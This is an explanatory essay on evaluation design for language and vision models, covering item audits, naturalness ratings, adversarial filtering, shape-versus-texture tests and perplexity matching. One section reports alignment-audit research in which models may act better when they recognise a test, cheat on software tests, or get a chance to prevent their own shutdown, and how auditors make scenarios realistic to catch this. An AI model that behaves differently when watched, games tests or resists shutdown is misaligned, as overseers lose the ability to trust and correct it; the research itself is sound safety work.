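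Some test builders instead have people pass or fail each item. Two contributors to *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) independently checked 690 items without seeing how models had answered them. An item passed only if, among other things, its question was unambiguous and its answer was valid and stable. In one panel of 300 questions, 92 failed. *MisleadQA* (2026) chose a sample of 150 items before its audit began and reported the results by item type. Both annotators approved 149 of the 150 on all three yes-or-no questions.

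These pass rates aren't comparable because the *MisleadQA* audit checked only whether the texts followed the intended construction, with the underlying facts taken as correct. An audit that passes nearly everything also does little to identify the weaker items, which is a reason to prefer graded ratings for naturalness.

Screening for bad wording can change a test's results. When *BenchMarker* removed questions with writing errors from existing benchmarks, model rankings changed more than when it removed random questions. Removing questions that had appeared online, or that had shortcuts to the answer, had no such effect.

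### Text that is natural to a model

Raters can only judge what seems natural to people. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) shows that good human writing can still be unusual for a model, and that this can cause misleading errors. The study tested English–German translation systems on contrastive pairs, each with a correct translation and a copy with one error added. As in the grammar tests, a system passes if it gives the correct version the higher probability.

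Vamvas and Sennrich deliberately included errors that the systems hardly ever make, such as replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing") or using the genitive after certain prepositions that require the dative. When they built the pairs from human translations, small systems trained to imitate larger ones passed 94.7% of the *Ding* pairs and 91.2% of the genitive pairs. From those scores alone, a reader would conclude that the systems sometimes made these mistakes. When they built the pairs from machine translations, the same systems passed 98.7% and 99.6%.

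They advise building pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a model will write. Human-written pairs remain useful for testing how robust a model is to improbable input. This advice applies only partly to concept tests, which usually ask a model to judge a story. A test builder could have a language model write the story from a fixed list of facts, then check by hand that the story still contains every condition of the definition. The model that writes the stories should not be one of the models under test, so that none of them has the advantage of reading its own prose. Perplexity can automatically flag text to which a model assigns low probability, but it doesn't separate unusual wording from unusual content.

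### Models as judges of realism

Using a model to rate items for naturalness could save money on human raters. The best evidence on how well this works comes from alignment audits, which put an AI model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves. A model may behave better if it recognises the situation as a test, so auditors have tried hard to make their scenarios realistic.

Petri is an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment of the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, another model that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite if the move looks implausible. The developers also revised the scenario instructions by hand. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2%, and the revised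 instructions alone by 21.7%.

Anthropic separates cues from the surroundings, such as inconsistent tool results, from cues in the task itself, such as giving the model unusual authority. Auditors can remove the surrounding cues, but many scenarios need the task cues to test anything. Similarly, writers can always improve the wording of a decorrelated item, but the sign and the definition still have to disagree.

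Several models also took less unprompted initiative in the audits that had been made more realistic. Judging from the transcripts, this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed them. A theft story can have the same problem if "which had asked her to leave it behind" is hidden in a paragraph about the office party. The story would read more naturally, but a wrong answer might only mean that the model overlooked the clause.

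Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and had it pick the more realistic. They measured realism by the win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit. A win rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart. In audits that tempted a coding model to cheat on software tests, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The coding model cheated about as often as before, so at least in that experiment the artificial surroundings had not been distorting the result much.

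Adding real materials did not fix an implausible scenario. In another audit, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Adding the real materials left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario without them raised it to 15.0%, and adding them to the rewritten version raised it only slightly more, to 19.3%.

Better-written messages had the same limit in a companion experiment on audits of flattery, where the auditor had a tool that imitated real users' messages. The win rate for the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, but the rate for whole transcripts did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour less often, but still cited the harmful subject matter and the overly tidy course of the conversation. Good wording doesn't make an implausible situation believable, so item writers should work out the situation before refining the wording.

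A model judge can also be wrong about what is real. When Kissane and colleagues had a judge compare pairs of real conversations, it consistently judged the harmless ones more realistic than the harmful ones. A judge that treats unusual events as fake would reject test items because they separate a definition from its usual signs.

The order of presentation also affects the win rate. Menon, who tested this measure as part of a mentoring programme for AI safety research, found that judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. The effect for Sonnet is larger than the gain from real deployment materials. When the same judges scored each transcript alone, every real transcript scored higher than every artificial one, which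 implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, the win rate with Sonnet as the judge was between 28% and 45%, even with the order balanced.

Builders who use such a judge should therefore show it every pair in both orders. They should also have a person review the items it flags and decide which to discard.

### Testing people on the same items

A story can be plausible and well written and still have a disputed answer. Some readers may feel that "theft" is too strong a word for Dana keeping some office equipment. To find out, the builder has to ask people the same question that the models will get, with the same instructions and the same definition, if the models receive one. These people should not be the ones who rated the items.

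A person's wrong answer doesn't always mean the item is bad, because people go by the usual signs too. It helps to ask for a one-sentence reason. If people missed the clause about permission, the author can make it more prominent. If they understood the story but use the word differently, the author should drop the item or state the definition in the test.

The threshold for keeping an item affects how many sound items are lost and how many ambiguous ones remain. Suppose people answer a sound item correctly 90% of the time and split evenly on an ambiguous one. If five people screen each item, requiring all five to agree with the author would discard 41% of the sound items. Requiring four out of five would keep 92% of the sound items, but also 19% of the ambiguous ones. Requiring eight out of ten would keep 93% of the sound items and about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

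*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, has a checklist for human baselines that suits concept tests equally well. Testers who follow it report how many participants they had, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources the participants had, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. High human accuracy in every cell would show that the items are clear to people, but the translation experiments suggest that they could still be odd for a model.

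### Why model failures are a bad filter

Many builders make a test harder by keeping the items that models get wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined one such method, a filter that trains many weak classifiers on a language model's representations of the items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the items that remained after filtering with the strongest model.

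Five people had labelled each of those items, and they had agreed less often on the surviving items than on the full set. Stronger filtering models generally left items with lower agreement. Phang and colleagues could not say how many of these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Model rankings also changed with the filter, and a model usually dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model.

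Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the share of wrong labels directly, using a large set of photographs that people had relabelled since its release. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 image classifiers got "wrong", the figure was 61%. Guo links the quantities with a formula:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of items with wrong labels before filtering, c is the share of those mislabelled items that survive, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of survivors with wrong labels. Suppose that a builder mislabels 5% of their theft stories, and that models are marked wrong on 90% of those but only 10% of the correctly labelled ones. The filter then keeps 14% of the stories as "hard", and θ = 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.14, so about 32% of the "hard" stories would be ones the builder mislabelled.

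Text benchmarks have the same problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions chosen because the models of the time failed them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks themselves.

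Filtering by failure can also create the gap that a test of definitions is supposed to measure. A model might make random errors on 20% of both congruent and decorrelated items. If the builder keeps every congruent item but only the decorrelated items that the model failed, the model's recorded scores will be 80% on congruent items and 0% on decorrelated ones.

It is better to treat a failure as a reason to reread the item. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sent questions that no model had solved back to their writers for another review. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) manually inspected 27 items on which every ordinary language model in its panel disagreed with the reference answer, and found that several were mislabelled. But a builder who rereads only the failures will correct only the mistakes that lowered models' scores, so a random sample of the items that models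 passed, drawn from every cell, should get the same check.

Careful human review can undo much of the damage. For ImageNet-A, people selected the clear images from photographs that had fooled a classifier. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in the original collection. Verified items can also stay difficult. Other models scored 22% on photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed, and still only 44% on the subset whose labels two separate relabelling projects had confirmed.

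### Reporting the losses

Every screen removes some kinds of item more than others. When Vamvas and Sennrich replaced human translations with machine translations, they dropped any they could not check automatically. Their set of pairs with missing clauses shrank from 1,104 to 1,025, but the set with wrongly used genitives shrank from 3,404 to 635. They acknowledge that the remaining pairs may lean towards unambiguous contexts.

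Screening a theft test for naturalness will probably remove more items from the cell of thefts without the usual signs than from all the other cells combined. If an author writes 100 stories for each cell, 95 of the ordinary burglaries might pass, but only 30 of the thefts committed openly. Those 30 would be the most believable open thefts, and perhaps the easiest. A good score on them would show that a model can recognise thefts like these, but not how it handles very strange ones.

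For each cell, the builder should report how many items were written, how many were revised, and how many were discarded because they were implausible or badly worded or because people disagreed about the answer. If a cell has lost nearly all its items, another author can try to fill it. For some concepts, nobody will be able to write a believable item in which the usual sign contradicts the definition, and the builder will have to weaken the sign instead, as researchers do with stylised images.

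## Weakening the usual sign instead of contradicting it

A test builder can also remove or weaken a usual sign and measure how much accuracy falls. The writer of a burglary story can leave out the mask and the darkness without adding a cheerful lunch party, and so needn't invent a situation in which the signs suggest the wrong answer, as a conflict design requires. Researchers call this alternative suppression. The most thorough comparison of the two designs comes from a dispute over whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture, such as fur or elephant skin. Neither shape nor texture defines a cat, so the parallel with theft is loose, but the dispute shows how much a test's result can depend on its design.

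### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their answer from small patches of an image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers first suppressed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings, which keep the shape. The networks did much worse on these than people did, but they had never seen such pictures in training, so the unfamiliar format could have caused the errors.

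They turned to conflict to avoid this problem. Using style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, they combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 images of textures to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. The sources came from 16 categories, and all four networks in the main comparison had classified every source correctly. In 80 of the pictures the shape and the texture belonged to the same category, so Geirhos and colleagues left those out of the score:

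shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue, so the score doesn't show how many pictures were excluded. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 1,280 pictures contain a conflict, and that a model gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 480 others. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, and 37.5% of the pictures are excluded. A model with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,200 others would also score 25%, although it recognised hardly anything. Geirhos and colleagues did report the share of pictures excluded, and noted that many seemed hard for both people and networks.

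### Faults in the conflict images

Style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually whitened the background and tested whether models represented each picture as more similar to one with the same shape or to one with the same texture. With the full background, ResNet-50 favoured shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it favoured shape slightly more often than texture, and several other models favoured shape 70% to 80% of the time. However, an untrained ResNet-50 also strongly favoured shape, so a preference on this measure needn't reflect anything a model has learned.

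Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. They compared how well networks recognised each category in stylised pictures, silhouettes and line drawings. Recognition of the stylised "shape" was correlated with recognition of line drawings but hardly with that of silhouettes, so it didn't capture the overall outline. Recognition of the stylised "texture" was also correlated with recognition of pure shapes, which suggests that the texture contained some shape information. One cue also often masked the other, as in a picture where a keyboard painted with elephant skin is no longer recognisable.

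The scoring also inflates the networks' results by considering only the 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test counts the answer as "cat", because rabbits aren't on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet label, CNNs named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%.

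Conflict images can be less strange than this. *3DB* (2021), which presents a tool for testing vision models on rendered 3D objects, put seven animal-skin textures on eight objects and produced nearly photorealistic pictures. The new textures reduced accuracy by 90% to 95% on objects that the network had previously classified correctly. Texture therefore also matters outside stylised pictures, although a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network switched to the texture's category.

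### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that when cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the model doesn't depend on that cue in ordinary images. They also objected that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

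They returned to suppression, using 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they made the photographs grey. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A grid of three by three breaks up the overall outline, and one of six by six also breaks up smaller parts. They tested twenty people and twelve models, and divided accuracy on the altered photographs by accuracy on the originals:

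| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

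The 27.6% is hard to interpret, though. A photograph cut into 36 shuffled pieces contains edges that no real photograph has, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the models. Silhouettes caused the same problem in 2018. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that their filters don't remove a cue completely, so a small loss could mean that a model doesn't rely on texture or that enough texture was left.

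### How much did each change remove?

Comparing two losses assumes that the two changes were equally severe. Shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more information about the object than smoothing does. Burgert and colleagues checked that each change affected the intended cue, but *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that such checks can't establish equal severity. Moving a picture of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its scores on the shape measures used in those checks, but the cat is just as easy to recognise.

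Jiang and colleagues instead measured how much harder a change makes it to tell the categories apart:

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from hand-designed image features instead of from the models under test. An SDI of zero means the categories are as separable as they were before the images were altered. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which weakens texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. This reverses the 2025 conclusion.

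Matching the severity may not fully explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no cut edges. Their preliminary test used one fixed strength for each change, without matching severity, and four of the five CNNs already lost more from blurring. The blur also damaged shape, lowering one of the two shape measures to 0.57 of its original value. The choice of operation may therefore matter as much as its strength, and neither study establishes which cue CNNs depend on more.

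Kim and colleagues avoid altering the same photograph in two ways. Their replacement for the cue-conflict test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that each present one cue in nearly pure form. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, are recognisable mainly by shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture. A model gets separate scores for shape and texture, each calculated as

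sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (rank of the correct label)

where N is the number of images and the rank is the label's position among all the model's guesses. A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as 1/2 and a correct hundredth guess as 1/100. A model that is weak on both cues no longer looks the same as one that is strong on both.

The images are also much easier to recognise. CNNs put the correct label first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. People agreed more about the textures than about the stylised pictures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues found that texture's share of the two sensitivities was 0.49, whereas the cue-conflict test gives a texture preference of 0.77.

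That share compares two abilities measured on different categories. A network that happens to be better at recognizing clocks than strawberries will seem to prefer shape. Since the two cues never compete in the same image, the share can't show which one the network would follow if they did.

### What only a conflict item can show

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends conflict items on the grounds that a network may be able to use shape and still ignore it whenever texture suggests a different answer. Kayyam ran both designs on the same simple images, training networks to distinguish striped squares from dotted circles. Either cue was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks mostly followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two designs agreed. The networks were small and the images only 28 pixels wide,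 so this is limited evidence that the designs will agree elsewhere.

They can easily disagree in a test of definitions. Imagine a model that answers "theft" whenever a story mentions a mask and applies the definition only when there is no mask. It would do well on suppressed items and fail a conflict item:

| What the model goes by | Theft with the mask removed | Masked man taking his own television |
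|---|---|---|
| the definition | correct | correct |
| the mask | wrong | wrong |
| the mask if there is one, otherwise the definition | correct | wrong |

A builder who tested this model only on stories without masks would conclude that it knew what theft was, which is true, and that it didn't rely on masks, which is false. Even a few conflict items are worth keeping alongside the suppressed ones if people rate them as natural.

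### Stripping a theft story

Without the mask, the late hour and the climb through the window, the ordinary burglary might become:

> A man goes into a family's house. He takes their television without their permission and keeps it.

Changing "without" to "with" turns the stripped story into a non-theft. The test builder needs both versions, because with only the theft version, a model that calls every story a theft would get full marks. If a model classifies the burglary correctly but does no better than guessing on the stripped pair, it probably relied on the usual signs.

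Suppression is less clean in a story than in a photograph. A model that relies only on masks will answer "no" to the stripped theft because it contains none, so the stripped theft is, strictly speaking, still a decorrelated item. But it is much less strange than the toaster story, because nothing in it suggests innocence and the author has nothing to explain away.

The definition can't be suppressed in the same way. Blurring the fur or warping the outline in a photograph of a cat still leaves a picture of a cat, but deleting the clause about permission leaves the story without a definite answer. A theft test can therefore measure the loss from removing the signs, but unlike the image studies, it has no second loss to compare that with.

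Some signs are also likely to survive the edit. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted names and direct gender terms from stories and news reports that language models had written, then tested how well a simple classifier could still identify the main character's gender. They measured this with AUC, the chance of ranking a random pair of texts in the right order (0.5 is guessing). With the full texts, AUC was at least 0.99 in every language. The deletions lowered it by 0.23 to 0.37 in English and 0.32 to 0.34 in Chinese, but by less than 0.04 in French. French also marks gender on many adjectives and other words, which probably let the classifier still identify it.

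A theft test can use the same check. The builder removes the usual signs from a varied set of stories, then trains a simple classifier to guess which stories originally had them. If the classifier succeeds, some trace of the signs remains, perhaps a verb such as "creeps" or a mention that the family is asleep.

### Stripped text can be odd too

Deleting the signs (the hour, the mask and the window) word by word would turn "At two in the morning a masked man climbs through a family's kitchen window" into "At a man climbs through a family's kitchen." That sentence is ungrammatical, and a model may answer wrongly for that reason.

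Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such edits make text for a model. They altered important words in film-review sentences and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if its surprisal was higher than that of 99% of the originals. For a small Gemma model trained to follow instructions, deleting the words made between 20% and 81% of the sentences abnormal, depending on how the researchers chose the words. Replacing them with a placeholder made at least 93% abnormal. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, the share was between 1% and 11%. Those rewrites were meant to reverse the review's verdict, whereas a stripped theft story has to keep its answer, but rewriting should still work better than deleting. The problem also varies between models. For a version of Gemma trained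 further on the reviews, no method made more than 2.3% of the sentences abnormal.

The removal method can also change how much accuracy drops. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) removed the same words from film reviews in several ways, and BERT's accuracy differed by up to 10 points between two of the methods. A test builder who used only one method could easily mistake a difference of that size for reliance on the signs.

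Deleting whole sentences can leave a text more natural than deleting individual words. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) compared the two using a statistical measure of distance from ordinary text. Word deletions scored 8.6 and sentence deletions 4.1. A test writer who plans to remove a sign can therefore put it in its own sentence, such as "He was wearing a mask", and delete that sentence later.

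Removing a sentence makes a story shorter and less detailed, even if the story still reads naturally. To account for this, the test builder can make a second version of the same burglary story that omits an equally long but irrelevant sentence instead, such as one about the colour of the kitchen, and compare the two drops in accuracy. If accuracy falls by 12 points without the mask and by 4 without the kitchen's colour, only about 8 of the 12 points are likely to come from removing the mask.

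## Matching items on perplexity

The toaster story will be unusual however well an author writes it, because few people have ever described anything like it. A test builder can therefore compare each decorrelated story with a congruent one to which a language model gives a similarly low probability. If the model under test still gets more of the decorrelated stories wrong, improbability alone is unlikely to be the reason. Perplexity is a convenient measure for this matching because a computer can score thousands of stories in minutes, but it measures oddness only roughly, and careless matching can make a test worse.

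### Scoring a story

The builder first chooses a scoring model, ideally the model under test, because the confound is how odd a story is for that model. If that model is a chatbot, its base model usually gives a better idea of how ordinary a story is, because chat training shifts probabilities towards text that an assistant would write.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) used base models in this way to investigate why chat models gave much less comprehensive answers under small constraints, such as writing without commas. It tested whether comprehensive text without commas is too improbable. This didn't explain the failure, because a Qwen model's comprehensive answers, which it produced in two passes, had a perplexity of 5.1, lower than the 5.6 of its poor answers.

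Only the story should count towards the score. A model that recognises the stolen toaster as theft gives "yes" a higher probability, so including the answer options would mix the knowledge under test into the measure used for matching. Shared instructions would dilute the differences between stories. Suppose two 40-token stories average 3.0 and 3.8 nats per token, and both follow the same 60 tokens of instructions at 2.0 nats per token. The full prompts average 2.40 and 2.72, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.32. The instructions can still come before the story in the scoring model's input, as long as their tokens don't count. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) similarly scores only the phrase of interest in a sentence, given the words before it.

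A 20-token story with a total log-probability of −60 nats averages 3 nats of surprisal per token, which gives a perplexity of e³, or about 20. A second story of the same length with a total of −76 nats averages 3.8 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 45, and is about nine million times less probable. Stories are easier to match on average surprisal than on perplexity, because a difference of 0.1 nats per token changes perplexity by about 2 points at 20 but nearly 5 at 45.

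### Correcting for length and word frequency

A rare word raises perplexity even in a perfectly ordinary sentence. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of two equally fluent sentences, one of which mentions France and the other Tuvalu. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (ln p(s) − ln u(s)) / L

Here p(s) is the probability that the model gives to the text s, L is the number of tokens, and u(s) is the probability found by multiplying the frequencies of the individual tokens, ignoring their order. Suppose the France sentence has 10 tokens, with ln p = −30 and ln u = −70, and replacing "France" with "Tuvalu" lowers both log probabilities by 5. The perplexities are then about 20 and 33, but both sentences have a SLOR of 4.

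SLOR tends to correct too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, compared it with a version whose corrections they fitted to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences:

score = (ln p(s) − β ln u(s) + γ) / L

SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0. In every model they tested, the best β was below 1 and the best γ was above 0, so SLOR overcorrected for both word frequency and length. For two of the larger models, fitting β and γ raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17. Larger models generally needed less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words from context.

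A builder who has already collected ratings of wording can fit β and γ in the same way. A simpler option is to match items separately on average surprisal, length and average word frequency. This also accounts for word frequency directly, which is useful because rare words can themselves cause errors, as in the numbat example.

### Pairing the stories and checking the balance

Each decorrelated story then needs a congruent partner with the same correct answer, so that a model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" affects both. The builder sets a limit on the difference in average surprisal, perhaps 0.1 nats per token, and uses each congruent story only once. The limit and the pairs should be fixed before anyone looks at the models' answers, or the choice of partners could influence the result.

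Closely matched pairs don't guarantee balanced groups. If every decorrelated story is 0.08 nats above its partner, each pair is within the limit, but the group means also differ by 0.08 nats. Statisticians usually check for this by dividing the difference between the group means by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the result is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, and a common rule of thumb is to keep it below 0.1. The builder should repeat the check for length, word frequency and the human ratings of plausibility and wording.

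### What an average hides

Two texts can match exactly on perplexity even if a model is much more likely to misread one of them. A text of twenty tokens at 3 nats each has a perplexity of about 20. So does a text with nineteen tokens at 2.5 nats and one at 12.5, because both total 60 nats. The first text might be slightly stiff throughout, while the second might be fluent apart from one startling word. A model could easily misread that word and have no trouble with the stiff text.

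In a 200-token story, the extra 10 nats on the startling word would add only 0.05 to the average, well within the matching limit.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a broad class of transformers, the design behind most language models. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. If a model confidently copies every opening stretch of some endless string, then at every sufficiently great length there is another string that it copies wrongly, with perplexity almost as low. The paper demonstrates this with a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, both in a small model trained for the task and in Gemma 3 4B, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts the correct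 output, not how odd an input is, but the averaging works in the same way.

The builder should therefore also record each story's highest token surprisal and where it occurs.

### Perplexity token by token

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tokens to find out why a model prefers one text to another. They used pairs of sentences that differ in only a few "pivotal" tokens, such as "herself" and "himself" in a sentence about Katherine. Each prompt contained both sentences, labelled, for example, as grammatical and ungrammatical. A second version had the labels the wrong way round.

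A model got an item right if the correctly labelled prompt had the lower perplexity. To see whether the pivotal tokens were responsible, Prins and colleagues calculated

plain proportion = (sum of changes at the pivotal tokens) / (sum of changes at all tokens)

where each change is the absolute difference in a token's perplexity between the two prompts. If the pivotal tokens change by 30 in total and all the others by 70, the proportion is 0.3. A second measure, the normalised proportion, keeps the direction of the changes. It takes the pivotal tokens' average share of the total and subtracts the share of the median token.

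They tested four open base models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three tasks concerned language (gender agreement, ambiguity, and whether a noun referred to something living) and the fourth stereotypes. Accuracy was not correlated with the plain proportion, so a model could do well on a task even if much of the change came from tokens other than the pivotal ones. Pivotal tokens mattered more than other tokens throughout. On the ambiguity task, they sometimes explained the whole difference by the normalised measure, but on gender agreement and living things they explained at most half. In the stereotype task, some of the difference came from the full stops.

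Prins and colleagues conclude that models rely on cues other than the expected ones, but their fifth task is a reason for some caution. The sentences in that task consisted of nonsense words, and the only difference was that one sentence contained a single real word. Even so, the normalised proportion reached only about 0.6. Prins and colleagues suggest that the real word changed the probabilities of the nonsense words around it. If so, a value of 0.5 in the grammar tasks may partly reflect the same effect.

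They also used perplexity instead of surprisal for single tokens, because it makes spikes stand out. A single token's perplexity is 1/p. If a rare token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its perplexity rises by 1,000. If a common token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its perplexity rises by only 18, although this drop is proportionally much larger (2.3 nats of surprisal compared with 0.7). A few rare tokens can therefore dominate the result, so surprisal is the safer choice for most concept tests.

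The method is easy to apply to the story about Dana's monitor and its congruent partner because they differ only in the clause about permission. The text before that clause has identical surprisal in both stories, so any difference must come from the clause or what follows it. When two stories are written separately, a spike in surprisal at the deciding fact suggests unusual content, while higher surprisal throughout suggests awkward wording or unfamiliar vocabulary.

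### Content and wording in one number

A whole-story score can't make that distinction, because the probability of a text depends on both its message and its form, as in Hu and colleagues' formula. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, show how easily message and form can be confused. They started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as one about John craving a glass of cold water, and changed the ending in several ways. "Water cold" breaks the grammar. "Cold tears" and "cold laptops" are both grammatical, but the first is a strange thing to crave and the second makes no sense.

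They predicted that the ungrammatical sentences would raise surprisal the most. But in all eight models, those sentences raised it less than the nonsensical ones and about as much as the merely strange ones. Matching on surprisal alone could therefore pair a grammatical sentence about craving tears with a scrambled one about water.

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, list four possible reasons for a low probability: the content doesn't fit its context, the language is ungrammatical, the meaning is awkward, or the content is reasonable but rare. A good decorrelated item should be improbable only for the last reason. Its partner should be too, but matching on perplexity doesn't ensure this. Here are three possible partners for the toaster story, with invented scores:

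| Story | Average surprisal | Why it is improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Guest openly steals a toaster (decorrelated) | 3.6 | rare content |
| Masked man steals a television at night | 3.0 | it isn't |
| "At night the masked man effected a non-consented taking of the television." | 3.6 | awkward wording |
| Masked man breaks in at night and steals the left shoe from every pair | 3.6 | rare content |

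The second and third partners have the same perplexity score, but only the one about the shoe thief is a fair comparison. If a model handles stilted English well but strange events badly, the awkwardly worded control will leave the gap as wide as before, and the test's builder will wrongly attribute the gap to the model's reliance on the usual signs.

Strict matching also removes the most informative stories. Suppose 100 stories of open theft are spread evenly between 3.2 and 4.2 nats per token, and no congruent story exceeds 3.5. With a limit of 0.1, only the 40 or so least surprising thefts can have a partner, and the test will leave out the other 60. Loosening the limit brings back the imbalance. It is better to write odd congruent stories on purpose, like the one about the shoes, and have people rate them along with the rest.

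Matching can even remove part of what the test is meant to measure. A model that strongly associates masks with theft will give a low probability to the sentence revealing that the masked man owns the television, so that sentence's surprisal may come from the same association that causes the wrong answer. If the builder finds a partner with an equally surprising sentence, the partner may cause errors of its own and make the model's reliance on masks look smaller. One compromise is to match on the rest of the story and report the surprisal of the deciding sentence separately.

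### Low perplexity is not naturalness

Conversely, text can have an ordinary score but look odd to a reader. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, constructed such sentences by repeatedly replacing words in natural eight-word sentences so that the probability fell under one model but stayed at least as high as before under another. They then asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. The nine models ranged from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2.

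People systematically preferred the natural sentences to the altered ones, even where a model rated the altered one at least as probable. In a comparison of two altered sentences, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" more probable (log-probability −40.45) than "You can reach his stories on an instant" (−64.92). All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence, and the language model RoBERTa also rated it more probable. Golan and colleagues searched for these failures, so the results don't show how common they are, and current models are much stronger than GPT-2.

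A milder form of the problem persists in newer models. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored several generated texts with OLMo2-13B. A text full of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. An unexpected word raises perplexity more in a short text, where little context leads up to it. A test builder who picks the lowest-perplexity version of each story could therefore end up with dull, repetitive stories.

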